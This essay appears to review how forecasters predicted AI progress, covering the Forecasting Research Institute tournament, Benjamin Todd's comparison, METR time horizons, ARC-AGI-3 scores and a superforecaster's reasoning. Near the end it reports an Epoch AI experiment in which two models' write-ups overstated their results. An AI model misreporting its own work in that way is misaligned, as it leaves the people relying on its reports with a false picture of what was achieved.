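In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI and climate change or superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Four were about AI, and the table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened.

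| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each result favors the experts by a factor of two to four. The four results aren't independent, because they all depended on the same advances in language models, and anyone who misjudged those advances was likely to get all four wrong. We therefore can't multiply the factors, which would give about 65 to 1.

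The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

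On average, members of neither group beat two simple rules: that nothing will change, and that the current trend will continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't clearly beat extrapolation. The questions favored the simple rules, since many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that careful judgment adds much to a trend line.

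We also can't tell from these scores whose long-range forecasts to believe, because participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought the various catastrophes were by 2100.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares many people's forecasts, including his own, with what AI had done over the previous year and a half. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. What they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

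Many of these forecasts came from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a monthly survey of 339 experts as well as superforecasters and members of the public. In 2025 the average expert gave a 28 percent chance that AI would improve little by 2030 and a 23 percent chance that it would progress rapidly.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
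| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
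| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and the six misses share a cause, so they are closer to one large surprise than to six separate ones. Some forecasters did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey whose median respondent expected a FrontierMath score of 40 percent by the end of 2025. The actual score was 40.7 percent. The median forecast was also close on most of the other tests, but it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

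*AI 2027*, a prominent scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they raised the figure to about 75 percent that July. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It forecast $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

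Todd also credits most forecasters with one correct call, which he made himself: AI hadn't yet had large effects on employment or economic growth.

### Did base rates cause the error?

The tournament's teams had to write down their reasons, which Hadshar (2023) collected in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* One team reported that some members projected from the impressive models of the past year or two, while others pointed out that the idea of AI was about 75 years old and had attracted many optimistic predictions that overlooked the difficulties. Other teams mentioned Kurzweil's record or the habitual optimism of experts. These forecasters were using much the same base rate that someone might have drawn from Armstrong and Sotala. One team cited Davidson's 8 percent alongside several higher estimates.

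But many of their reasons were inside views, which don't rely on base rates. Teams doubted that larger models would be enough without a new breakthrough, or that a system good at one task would become good at others. One team noted that if spending on computing kept growing at the recent rate, it would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than even the biggest companies could afford.

The reasons in Hadshar's collection concern distant questions, such as the date of advanced AI, so they don't directly explain the misses on MATH or the Olympiad. The distant forecasts also didn't follow consistently from any one method. In a survey after the tournament, about 26 percent of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, while about 38 percent agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072.

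Superforecasters' unfamiliarity with AI probably contributed to their errors. They had earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within six months, in fields where news reports cover much of what a forecaster needs to know. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the professional forecasters missed by the widest margins in Steinhardt's contest on AI test scores. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt, who works in machine learning, and from the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus.

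Knowing the field was not enough to forecast well, however, since AI researchers expected that AI would not solve a famous mathematical problem until about 2054. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a similar survey, warns that AI researchers are not unusually skilled at forecasting and that question wording can substantially change their answers.

Neglect of recent trends seems to explain more. Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older rate, so he often forecast something halfway between. Kahneman and Tversky's formula similarly pulls a forecast toward the average when the evidence is unreliable. His approach was reasonable, but the faster trend continued. Todd had also misread the test scores. On a steady exponential trend, a score that doubles from 2 to 4 percent will later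 go from 10 to 20 percent in the same amount of time, not from 10 to 12. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

The tournament's teams had the same choice between a long record, seventy-five years of disappointment, and a short one, ten years of rapid progress. Both records are past data, so the teams erred more by giving so much weight to the distant past than by using the past at all.

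### A superforecaster at work

One forecast shows that a base rate sometimes matters little. The panel asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. People had solved one of these seven famous mathematical problems. Dan Mayland explains how he answered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

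The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution. A solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, so Mayland gave that only a 2 percent chance. He then estimated that the problems were about 100 years old on average. At a rate of one solution in roughly 700 problem-years, the six open problems would have about a 4 percent chance of producing another within five years.

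Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40 percent, while the median expert and the median superforecaster on the panel both gave about 20 percent. The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis in early 2025 that DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland took this fairly seriously, even though Hassabis was a chief executive talking about his own company.

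In September 2026, AI solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In November, it solved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium problems. Neither solution can satisfy the two-year rule before 2028, so Mayland's 2 percent forecast for 2027 still looks right, although anyone who took it as a forecast of progress in mathematics would have been badly misled.

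The panel's forecast of 20 percent was already about five times the historical base rate, but it was still too low.

### A steady curve and sudden scores

Forecasters who use recent AI progress as a historical case have to decide how to measure it. METR, an organization that tests AI models, uses the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour, and it had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.

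Going from 1 hour to 27 takes about 4.8 doublings, which would have taken 33 months at the old rate but took 20. By AI Impacts' method, the jump is therefore 13 months, far below the ten years it requires for even a moderate discontinuity. The change of tasks makes this figure rough, but no plausible correction would raise it to ten years. Extrapolating the old trend would still have given a badly wrong forecast, only about 7 hours for November 2026.

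Scores on single tests moved very differently. In ARC-AGI-3, a player must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored below 1 percent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the same setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

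A score can jump like this while the ability it measures grows steadily. Suppose the odds that a model solves a puzzle start at 1 to 99 and double every month.

| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 14% | 24% | 39% | 56% | 72% |

The score rises 13 points in the first four months and 58 in the next four, although the odds grow at the same rate throughout. Selection exaggerates the effect. Researchers design new tests to be hard for current models, so scores start near zero, and a test that models have just mastered gets more attention than one they still fail.

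AI progress was sudden in the sense that it surprised most of the people who had made numerical forecasts of it. Measured progress sped up without a large jump in time horizons, and the newest tests have too little history to show how many years of earlier progress their leaps represent. The invention itself wasn't sudden, since neural networks go back to the 1950s. Adoption is harder to classify, because revenue grew faster than almost anyone had forecast, but at the end of 2025 people were still doing about 94 percent of work tasks without AI.

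### Where progress has been slower

Self-driving taxis provided 0.27 percent of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Mayland expected 2.2 percent in 2027, while the median expert on the panel expected 7.3 percent. He thinks AI gains abilities quickly but that they come into use slowly, because companies have to build the cars and win approval city by city. It is too early to tell which forecast will be closer, but factories had a similar delay in adopting electric motors.

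AI research may be another slow area. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

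This is direct evidence that models which excel at well-defined tasks can still do poorly at open-ended research. It is weaker evidence that they will keep doing poorly, given how fast scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose. Repeating the experiment would show whether models are getting better at such research, but that requires a human discovery the models haven't read about. Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better but didn't fully solve the task, and both already knew the method.
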